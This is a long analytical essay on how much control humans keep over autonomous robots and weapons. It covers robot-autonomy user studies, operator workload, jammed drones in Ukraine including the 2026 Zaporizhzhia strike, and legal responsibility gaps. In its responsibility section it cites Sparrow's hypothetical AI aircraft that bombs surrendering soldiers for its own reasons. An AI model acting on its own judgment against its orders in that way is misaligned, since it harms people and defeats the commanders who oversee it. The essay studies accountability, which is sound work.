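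The closest support comes from a study by Marble, Bruemmer and Few (2003), *Lessons learned from usability tests with a collaborative cognitive workspace*, in which people searched a building with a robot. According to the later chapter, the participants fell into two groups. Those who understood and trusted the robot's behavior did much better than they had with plain remote control. The others said the robot's initiative confused them, and did worse than with remote control. A capable robot can therefore hinder people who don't understand what it is doing, although some of them may have felt confused because they were already doing badly.

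In later experiments, the more capable robot helped even beginners. In the first of the 2005 experiments, 107 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 78, had one minute to find five objects with a robot they could see only through its interface. Those in shared mode, where the robot did most of the driving, found an average of 2.87 objects, compared with 2.35 for those who drove it themselves in safe mode.

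Another of the 2005 experiments used 20 teams of six, mostly high-school students, who divided the driving, navigation and camera work among themselves. Teams in shared mode found three mannequins in an average of 467 seconds, against 641 seconds in safe mode. They also made fewer steering errors, 16.8 against 25.1, but mainly because their runs were shorter, as both groups made a little over two errors a minute. Some drivers came to trust the robot's suggestions more than their teammates' and refused to turn when told to.

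The remaining experiment tested whether a better picture of the robot's surroundings would reduce confusion. Sixty-four visitors to a science centre had three minutes to explore a maze with the robot in safe mode. All had a flat map on the screen. Half also had video, and the other half had a three-dimensional map showing the walls as the robot had detected them. The joystick vibrated whenever someone kept pushing in a direction the robot had blocked, so the number of vibrations gave a rough count of misunderstandings.

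The two groups explored about equally well, but the joystick vibrated an average of 11.0 times for people with the three-dimensional map and 14.3 times for those with video. The map therefore helped, but people still tried to drive into something nearly four times a minute. Those with the map felt hardly more in control, rating their control 7.2 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for those with video. The map interface needed 64,000 bits per second, about 47 times less than the 3 million needed for the video alone. Bruemmer later estimated in the magazine that such drawings need 50,000 times less data than live video, a far larger reduction than this result.

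In a later search experiment by the Idaho team, the robot usually took the widest path in shared mode, so people who wanted it to enter a narrow corridor had to take control, point it the right way and hand control back. In collaborative tasking mode, they set a goal, saw the robot's planned route on the map and could drag points on the route to change it, but the joystick did not work until the robot had finished. In this mode, 81 percent of people had no joystick vibrations at all, compared with 33 percent in shared mode.

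That comparison is weaker evidence that tasking mode was easier than it seems, because participants couldn't make joystick errors while the joystick was switched off. The addition problems they answered while they worked are better evidence. Participants in tasking mode answered 102 problems in total, taking an average of 25 seconds on each, while those in shared mode answered 58 and took 49 seconds. People in tasking mode also felt more in control, even though the software had taken some of their control away. For military robots, this result is both encouraging and worrying, because an operator's confidence may be a poor guide to what the operator can change.

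The most direct evidence about preferences comes from experts. In *How Training and Experience Affect the Benefits of Autonomy* (Bruemmer, Nielsen and Gertman, 2008), 18 people used a robot to search a building for two radioactive sources. They were bomb-disposal personnel who had used the same model of robot in the field, emergency responders (with one combat engineer) who had not used robots, and nuclear engineers. Each person tried three arrangements: a joystick with video, a joystick with video and a map, and a "target" mode in which they marked a spot on the map and the robot planned its own route there.

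Thirteen of the 18 participants preferred the target mode, which gave the robot the most autonomy. Three preferred the joystick with the map, and two preferred the joystick without it. Average scores for locating the sources rose from 14.2 with the joystick alone to 15.5 with the map and 17.7 with the target mode. A score of 18 to 20 counted as excellent. The emergency responders improved most, from 10.2 to 17.8. The nuclear engineers hardly improved, and only two of the five preferred the target mode.

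Experts therefore do not simply prefer less capable robots. The target mode also showed them the robot's intended path. Their choice fits the idea that people welcome autonomy when they can predict it, but the experiment did not include an equally capable robot that hid its route, so it is unclear how much of the appeal came from the display and how much from the automation. The organisation that built the software also ran most of these tests.

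### One operator, several robots

All these people had only one robot to understand, but an operator with several must leave most of them unwatched, and may return to find that one has moved, changed its task or got stuck. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Crandall and Goodrich compare this lack of attention to a delay on the radio link. While the operator attends to one robot, the others must work without new instructions, as a rover on Mars does while a signal travels from Earth.

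How well a robot performs when its operator looks away depends on its autonomy. The performance of a joystick-controlled robot collapses almost immediately. A fully autonomous robot keeps performing at the same level, but below what a good driver could achieve, and it can handle a narrower range of tasks. A robot that follows points marked on a map falls in between.

Goodrich's calculation in the first section used a robot's neglect time (or neglect tolerance) and the interaction time it then needs to work out how many robots one person can run. Researchers call this number the fan-out:

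Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a robot can search alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the operator can help five others while it searches. The fan-out is therefore 10 ÷ 2 + 1, or six robots.

This works only if the robots need help one at a time. If smoke fills the building and confuses all six at once, the last one will wait ten minutes before the operator begins to help it. Smaller variations also cause delays. If the ten and two minutes are only averages, and the actual times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), standard queueing theory predicts that about 1.15 robots will be waiting for help on average. The operator will still have nothing to do about 19 percent of the time, because requests come in bunches with gaps between them.

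The formula also overestimates the fan-out if the interaction time covers only the repair. An operator returning to a robot must first find out where it is, work out why it is in trouble and predict what it will do next. If this adds two minutes to the two-minute repair, the fan-out falls to 10 ÷ 4 + 1, or 3.5, so the operator can run only three robots. The real figure may be lower still, because an operator with more robots has more to remember and more chances to confuse them.

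Soldiers may have even less time to spare. Young and Kott consider one soldier commanding a team of three to ten small robots, probably while still fighting as a member of a platoon. If that soldier could give the robots a quarter of his attention, he would have three minutes in every twelve, enough for one of the robots in this example but not two. Better automation will raise the number of robots he can handle, but Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) warn that working with several machines can easily overload one person even when the machines are highly automated.

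### Where remote operators look

The fan-out formula assumes that operators know which robot needs them. Some remote operators of delivery and rescue robots watch several video feeds continuously, while others wait for an alert. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) studied where people look when watching two robots. Twelve volunteers each watched eight minutes of recorded video, with three camera views of each robot, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The robots worked in a kitchen or living room, or searched a hallway for a missing person.

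Zhou and colleagues scored each robot activity by dividing its share of people's gaze switches to the robot by its share of the time. Gripping objects, for example, would score 2 if it took up 10 percent of the time but drew 20 percent of the switches. Precise movements of the arm and gripper scored above 1, so they drew more than their share of attention, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1.

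This pattern could be dangerous, because a stuck robot often looks idle. One participant described getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to find something new. Another said, "most of the time I couldn't understand what the robot was trying to do." Zhou and colleagues concluded that people watched steadily when they could tell what a robot was doing, but passively when they could not. If that is right, operators may pay the least attention to the robots they understand least.

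The evidence is preliminary. The volunteers could not control the robots, and the study did not test whether they missed anything important. The volunteers were also told to talk to the robots throughout so that they would stay focused, which may have changed where they looked. One participant later doubted their own explanations and could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or had created a false memory. Interviews with operators after an accident could have the same problem.

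### Commanding a group

Operators can supervise more robots by not directing each one individually. Young and Kott describe a "playbook" approach, in which the operator picks a ready-made plan, such as guarding a building, and the robots divide up the work. In a swarm, many simple robots follow general orders and coordinate among themselves. Fan-out is then a poor measure of the operator's job, because the operator no longer attends to each robot separately. The operator has to judge whether the group as a whole is doing what it should, and one robot's odd movement may be a fault or a normal part of the plan.

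Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2010), in *The Combat Causal Reasoner Approach to Robotic Control*, tested plays with one robot and a five-person infantry squad using airsoft guns. The robot had six plays, including following the machine gunner, firing at the enemy and bringing ammunition. It chose among them itself, using sensors that recorded the soldiers' positions, aim, rate of fire and heartbeats. Driving the robot with a joystick took up 70 percent of the operator's mission time. When the robot chose its own plays, the operator spent about 10 percent of the time monitoring it.

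The fall in effort is large, but only one person played the operator, and the researchers measured effort by joystick commands in one condition and by how long the operator held up a hand to signal monitoring in the other. A small set of plays should be easier to predict than free movement, but the operator still has to know what triggered each one. For example, if a soldier stopped shooting during a firefight and showed signs of stress, the robot would move between that soldier and the enemy. A frightened soldier who was deliberately holding fire could set off the same play. The researchers measured how much attention the operator gave the robot, but not whether the operator would have noticed it starting the wrong play.

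## What control remains when a drone has no link to its operator?

The people in these tests could at least look at a screen, and most could send a command. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have tried attack drones that send nothing back and accept no commands after launch. People can control such a drone only through what they decide before it takes off.

### Why jamming drives autonomy

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Defenders tend to put jammers close to whatever they want to protect, so interference is worst near the target, when the drone is farthest from its pilot. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter is one kilometre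 from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the pilot's. Pilots therefore often lose contact in the last stretch of the flight, when they most need to see what they are about to hit.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects* says that for three years, dense electronic warfare and air defences had kept both armies in the war from using aircraft or drones to cut off the front from the forces and supplies behind it. Jamming an operator's commands does not affect a drone that needs none. If the drone also transmits nothing, defenders cannot find it by listening for its signals, so they need other defences. The institute's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update, July 25, 2025* (2025) reports that Russia had tested a laser against drones that jamming does not affect.

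Some drones are supposed to pick their own targets when jammed. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov describes a Russian drone that selects the most valuable target, even after losing satellite navigation. Klochkov was describing an enemy's weapon, though, and it is harder to learn from wreckage how well a drone chooses targets than what equipment it carries.

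An army whose drones face jamming can still leave the choice of target to a person. Both sides in the war in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands without radio, although the fibre limits their range and can snag. Armies also want autonomy for other reasons. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, wants "robots and drones" to do the fighting wherever possible to save soldiers' lives, according to NV's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says*. In Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*, he said the ministry aimed to put machine vision and AI on "100%" of front-line drones. How much control operators would lose depends on what the machine vision is used for.

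### Following a target and choosing one

Suppose an operator sees an army truck beside a farmhouse and marks it on the video. Jamming then cuts the link, but the drone keeps the truck in view and flies into it. If a child runs out of the farmhouse, the operator cannot call off the attack. Still, the operator has seen this particular truck and what was around it, and the drone flies without the operator for only a short time. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, says that until recently neither side used machine vision on a large scale except to guide drones to targets that operators had already marked.

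Now suppose the operator sends the drone to the same farm with instructions to attack trucks. It may find the army truck or the one that collects the milk. The operator has chosen a type of target without seeing the particular truck the drone will attack.

A drone with no link to its operator may still be flying to coordinates that a person picked, as a cruise missile can. Investigators therefore need evidence about its software to show that it selected its own target.

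### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

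Reports from that day differ slightly. That evening, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Shpodareva, 2026) gave the emergency service's count of two dead, an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man, and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. Karpii probably died later of his injuries. The emergency service said the attack came in the morning, while prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* put it in the afternoon. Such discrepancies are common in early reports and don't cast doubt on whether the strike happened.

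The claim that the drone was autonomous reached a wide audience seven weeks later, when The New York Times published the findings of Ukrainian officials, forensic investigators and drone experts. They believe operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, using stored images of the terrain to stay on course. Once it was close, software would pick the exact point to hit by detecting objects it had been trained to recognise, reportedly including propane tanks.

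The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider says it failed to get around a nearby building, and Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says it crashed into a wall. A navigation failure, rather than a bad choice of target, therefore seems to have killed these three people. A drone with a fixed route and no recognition software could have hit the same building. A pilot with working video might have steered around it, but the drone might then have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station where people had stopped their cars.

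Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts think the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". The same experts say people had chosen the petrol station as the target, so the phrase describes the drone's flight but not the whole attack.

### What the wreckage shows

The best-supported claim about these drones is that they had no link to an operator. According to Meduza, they had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Without antennas, the drones could not have received commands either, a possibility that radio silence alone would not rule out.

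Investigators also found small Nvidia computers inside the drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made them. But a drone with such a computer can still have a pilot. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) describes one that had the same type of computer and a radio link for flying it by hand.

The case that the Molniya could choose its target therefore depends on what was stored on its computer. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted, so experts could examine its terrain images and code. A drone that only follows a route could also use such images, so the code is the only evidence of target choice. The experts said it showed what the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, but the public has only their description of it.

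It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza attributes it to "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", but The Insider says that experts found the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters the remains of two drones with these computers. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii, so readers have to infer its equipment from similar drones.

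Ukraine has an obvious interest in publicising a Russian "killer robot", but it did not invent the claim to explain these deaths. Three days before the strike, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Kostenko, 2026) reported a warning from the Ukrainian electronics expert known as Flash that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. Flash had also published the photographs of the drone that Litnarovych describes, so the warning and the photographs come from the same person.

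Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. She has been cautious about claims of killer robots. In an earlier interview with Scott Nover of GZERO, she said that people at the front laughed at the idea and told her "we're so far from real killer robots". But her assessment of the strike depends on the accuracy of the Ukrainian findings.

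### The test near Bakhmut and the trials in Crimea

Ukraine may have used such drones to kill two years earlier. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test of ten quadcopters in what he called "Terminator mode" in a New Scientist article, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates to 10 June 2026. The drones had no connection to anyone and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of the drone, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

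Published accounts mostly agree on the basic facts. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* dates the test to 2024, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it in about the middle of that year, near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Another Small Wars Journal article says that two Russian soldiers died, while *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says at least two. But all the accounts trace back to Kokhanovskyy, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. The drones sent no video, so somebody must have counted the dead by other means.

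Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting. But he says his company has not repeated the test, and someone inventing a success to sell drones would probably have claimed more than one.

The trials in Crimea have a more official source but fewer public details. Fedorov said in an interview published on 31 July 2026 that Ukraine's forces were testing AI there that selects targets independently. Meduza wrote in late August that nobody had reported any deaths from these attacks, though some may have gone unreported. In PBS's *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9*, the Russian-installed head of Crimea says, without giving details, that an overnight Ukrainian attack killed three people. Nothing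 connects those deaths to the trials, but his statement does not rule out a connection.

The trials are hard to reconcile with Ukraine's stated rules. According to one Small Wars Journal article, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Read literally, this would ban the lock-on software that both armies use widely. The journal's other article more plausibly describes the ban as covering only fully autonomous targeting at that stage. Even this narrower ban seems to forbid what Fedorov described, unless the rules exempt tests.

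### From planning to aftermath

The table shows what remains for the operator of a drone that has no link and chooses its own target.

| Stage | What the operator can know | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | What maps, recent images and reports show, and how the software did in tests | The place, the time, the types of target and whether to attack at all |
| Launch | Anything new that other observers have reported | The settings, or the decision to launch |
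| Flight | Nothing from the drone | Nothing |
| Target choice | The kinds of object the software looks for | Nothing |
| Aftermath | What other drones, news reports or the enemy reveal | The settings for the next launch |

Operators have the most freedom at the planning stage, but they may not know how the drone will apply their instructions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a legal scholar, notes that the software learns to recognize a category of target from examples that don't include the actual target. Software trained on photographs of propane tanks might mistake a water tank for one. Test results can also go out of date. Small Wars Journal notes that armed forces write rules for a piece of equipment when they acquire it, but a software update a week later may greatly expand what it can do.

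Launch is the operator's last chance to stop the attack, because no command can reach the drone afterwards. A Patriot crew that fires by mistake can still abort the missile in flight, but the operator of an unlinked drone can't abort its attack and wouldn't know if there was a reason to. Bainbridge's problem of the bored supervisor disappears, since the operator has nothing to supervise.

When the drone selects a target, any recognition error can lead to an attack. The detector in the earlier example gave ten false warnings for every correct one, but people could ignore them, whereas nobody sees the warnings when a drone has no link to its operator.

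The operator may learn very little afterwards about what the drone did. Small Wars Journal warns that such drones can leave no operator logs or video for a review, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz says it becomes impossible to verify what the drones saw or targeted. Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception, because the Ukrainians could read the drones' computers, but the people who launched the drones could not. Even the Ukrainians found only the drone's instructions, not a record of its last seconds, and encryption would have hidden the instructions as well. The launching side needs this information to correct mistakes. Russia sent its drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves, so a fault in one wave could easily recur in the next before anybody discovered it.

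### Does choosing the place, time and type of target count as control?

Some lawyers argue that operators who launch a drone they cannot contact remain responsible for what it does, because they assessed the risks beforehand. Artillery is one reason to think that assessing risks before launch can be real control. A gunner cannot recall a shell and may never see where it lands, yet few people would say the gunner had no control over the attack. A drone's operators can likewise protect most people from it by limiting it to a small area, a short period and a narrow type of target.

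Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing before treaty talks in Geneva, rejects this. He calls human control over drones on jammed missions "an illusion", and says of Zaporizhzhia that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Whether a court could convict them is a separate question, but this description understates what they decided. By the Ukrainian account, they also chose a particular petrol station in a city. They didn't need live video to know that it would have customers. Most of the danger came from the operators' choice of that station.

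His argument is stronger when the danger depends on what happens after launch. Suppose a road is empty when the drone takes off, and civilians come along it at random, once every 30 minutes on average. The chance that nobody has arrived after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/30):

- After one minute, about as long as an artillery shell might fly, it is 97 percent.
- After 30 minutes, it is 37 percent.
- After two hours, it is 2 percent.

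The comparison with artillery therefore works for a short flight to a place that somebody has just checked, but it gets worse with every minute the drone is in the air. It also fails when the drone searches a large area. Shells that miss fall around the aiming point in a pattern that gunners know, whereas a drone that mistakes one object for another may strike anywhere it is free to search.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that learning systems can reach their goals in ways their designers did not foresee. In the research he cites, simulated players learned to play hide-and-seek by trial and error. The Molniya's software reportedly worked very differently, by matching camera images to a list of objects. Such a drone is more likely to misidentify an object than to reach its goal in an unforeseen way.

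According to Kokhanovskyy, the operators in the test near Bakhmut chose an area and let the drones attack everything they found there. Their control was then limited by how well they knew who was inside. They might know this fairly well for open ground between two armies, though some residents stay in front-line towns. But no one could have known before launch whether a soldier there would be trying to surrender when a drone arrived, whereas a pilot watching the video might have seen it.

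Pilots with a live link do not always use it to spare people. Human Rights Watch found that attacks by Russian quadcopters, small drones that operators can fly from a smartphone or handheld controller, killed at least 30 civilians and injured another 483 in Kherson between 1 May and 16 December 2024. A link lets an operator who notices a mistake stop the attack, but it does not protect civilians whom the operator means to hit. The people who sent the Molniya to Zaporizhzhia could have avoided the deaths by choosing a different target, but they could not have prevented them once the drone was in the air.

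## Who answers for harm that the operator could not foresee or prevent?

Three people died at Zaporizhzhia when a drone hit a building on its way to the petrol station its operators had selected. Whether anyone answers for those deaths depends partly on whether answering means blame, punishment or compensation, because each has different conditions.

| Kind of responsibility | Who bears it | Main condition | What can follow |
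|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Anyone who contributed | The person knew enough and could have acted differently | Criticism, remorse, a lost reputation |
| Criminal guilt | An individual | The person did the act with the state of mind that the offence requires | Prison or another sentence |
| Command responsibility | A military commander | Subordinates committed crimes that the commander should have prevented or punished | The same |
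| State responsibility | A country | Its armed forces broke international law | Compensation, an apology |
| Manufacturer liability | A company | Its product was defective, or it was careless, and this caused harm | Damages |

One event can lead to some forms of accountability and not others. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability, but no court convicted anyone for shooting it down. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that military AI could create an "accountability gap" in which legal and moral responsibility do not coincide.

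### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people answer only for what they control. To have control in this sense, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. A manufacturer passes control to the user through an instruction manual that specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns the house down through normal use of a candle is therefore to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

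Matthias thought that learning machines break this arrangement. He first imagined a technician on Earth steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the rover falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. He then imagined a rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. If this rover falls into a hole, the technician did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover collected the misleading records on Mars.

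Some machines learn by trial and error while they work, so they cannot improve without making mistakes. If they use neural networks, they store what they have learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so the programmer cannot check it for errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

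The weak point in the argument is the step from "nobody could predict this mistake" to "nobody had enough control". Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge in a footnote, because knowing that most lifts run well guarantees nothing about any one lift. But people often answer for risks they knew only as averages. A company that knows a few of its lifts will fail can decide whether to sell them, what to tell buyers and whether to fit an emergency brake. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the danger.

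Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft identifies them correctly but bombs them for reasons of its own, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

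The programmers could reply that they had warned the buyer about the risk, or that a machine built to make its own choices will make some they did not intend. Sparrow compared them to parents, who do not answer for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for the shells that land off target, but Sparrow thought it unfair to punish an officer for a machine's choice that the officer's orders did not determine. He also rejected punishing the machine, because punishment requires a wrongdoer who can suffer, and he did not believe machines would ever suffer.

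Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires that someone can answer for each death. Killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them "like vermin". So it is wrong, in his view, to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

He conceded that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. Most of today's are too. The Molniya's software could reportedly recognise a propane tank, but that is far simpler than weighing up whether to take prisoners.

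Sparrow also compared his imagined machines to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to answer for them, but this comparison also supports his critics. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Using the children in combat was itself the crime, so the judges did not need to decide who was to blame for each shot they fired. Governments could likewise make it a crime to launch a dangerously unpredictable weapon.

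### The commander who deploys the weapon

Others deny that there is a responsibility gap. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that the people who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for the results and for how well they assessed the risks beforehand. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, uses the military chain of command to settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do.

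A blank check partly answers Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, because an officer who volunteers to take the blame has less reason to object to it. It would work well enough for deciding who must resign, but badly in a criminal court, where a conviction normally depends on what defendants did and knew, not on the blame they agreed to accept.

*Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014) gives the most concrete account of the commander's responsibility. Trsek, a US Air Force officer, argues that responsibility moves up the hierarchy and is "not lost in the machine". The paper defines the risk of using a weapon as the probability that it misidentifies its target multiplied by the consequence. Commanders could program a weapon to attack only when its confidence in a target passes a set level. A commander who lowers that level so that the weapon attacks more often accepts more risk and is responsible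 for it.

Harm that surprises an operator may be predictable to a general. If each launch has a 2 percent chance of hitting the wrong target, a sergeant who launches one drone can reasonably expect it to go well. A general who authorises 300 launches should expect about six mistakes, and the chance of no mistakes is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. But the general can know this only if somebody has measured the error rate in realistic conditions and reported it. Little of what tests revealed about the Patriot missile system's mistakes was passed on.

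### Intent under Article 30

Knowing that some attacks will go wrong is usually not enough for a war-crimes conviction. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a death if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty, so awareness of a risk, even a serious one, does not meet that test.

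If an operator sends a drone with no communications link to destroy army trucks and it kills a family in a milk truck, the obvious charge is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. But the operator meant to hit soldiers. A second possible charge is launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. The operator would have needed to know this before launch, and the drone sent nothing back afterwards. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore thinks commanders are unlikely to be prosecuted when a system causes deaths they could neither foresee nor observe.

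The general who authorised 300 launches knew that some would fail. But a prosecutor would have to tie the general's intent to a specific attack, and near-certainty that some of the 300 would fail may not prove that the general intended the harm from any one of them. The law of war also tolerates some accidental civilian deaths.

Command responsibility has a lower standard, but it still requires a crime by a subordinate. Under Article 28, a military commander can be guilty if he or she should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps against them. A drone cannot commit a crime, and an operator who lacked intent has not committed one either, so the commander cannot be guilty under this article.

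Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses Zaporizhzhia to illustrate the problem with intent, asking "Who intended those deaths?" It is not the best example because, by the Ukrainian account, the operators meant to hit the petrol station. If the station was not a military target, prosecutors could charge them with intentionally attacking a civilian object without having to show that anyone had selected the victims. Article 30 is a bigger obstacle when people aim at a lawful target with a machine they cannot predict.

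The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard. In its case against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, it held that attacking civilians "wilfully" can include attacking them recklessly. Under a similar standard, a commander would be liable for launching a drone over a busy road if he knew that it often confused trucks with cars, but not if nobody had told him.

### The moral crumple zone

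Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that people will instead blame the wrong person. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame and so protects the machine's reputation, even if the operator had little control over the machine.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. About two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started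 the accident.

Official rules can also put the blame on the operator. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. For certification, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then fails, the autopilot has still worked correctly by that standard, so the failure is attributed to the pilot.

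Operators do not always get the blame. Elish discusses the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients felt pain. This suggests that moral crumple zones are most likely after sudden, public accidents in which somebody appears to have had a chance to intervene.

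Elish draws largely on American press coverage and official reports, and she does not claim to have studied legal liability. Her evidence therefore does not show whether courts assign blame as the press does, but a crash in Arizona provides evidence from one case.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Soon afterwards, Elish recounts, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

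The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded:

| Seconds before impact | How it classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
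| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered people doing so.

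The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and it did not alert the operator when this wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

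Volvo's own collision warning and emergency brakes were off. Uber disabled them whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test, the car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

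Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked down again from six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. Simple arithmetic supports this. An operator who noticed Herzberg two seconds after the radar did, and took another 1.5 seconds to brake, would have started braking about 42 metres away and, at the braking rate the police calculated for that road, stopped in about 22 metres.

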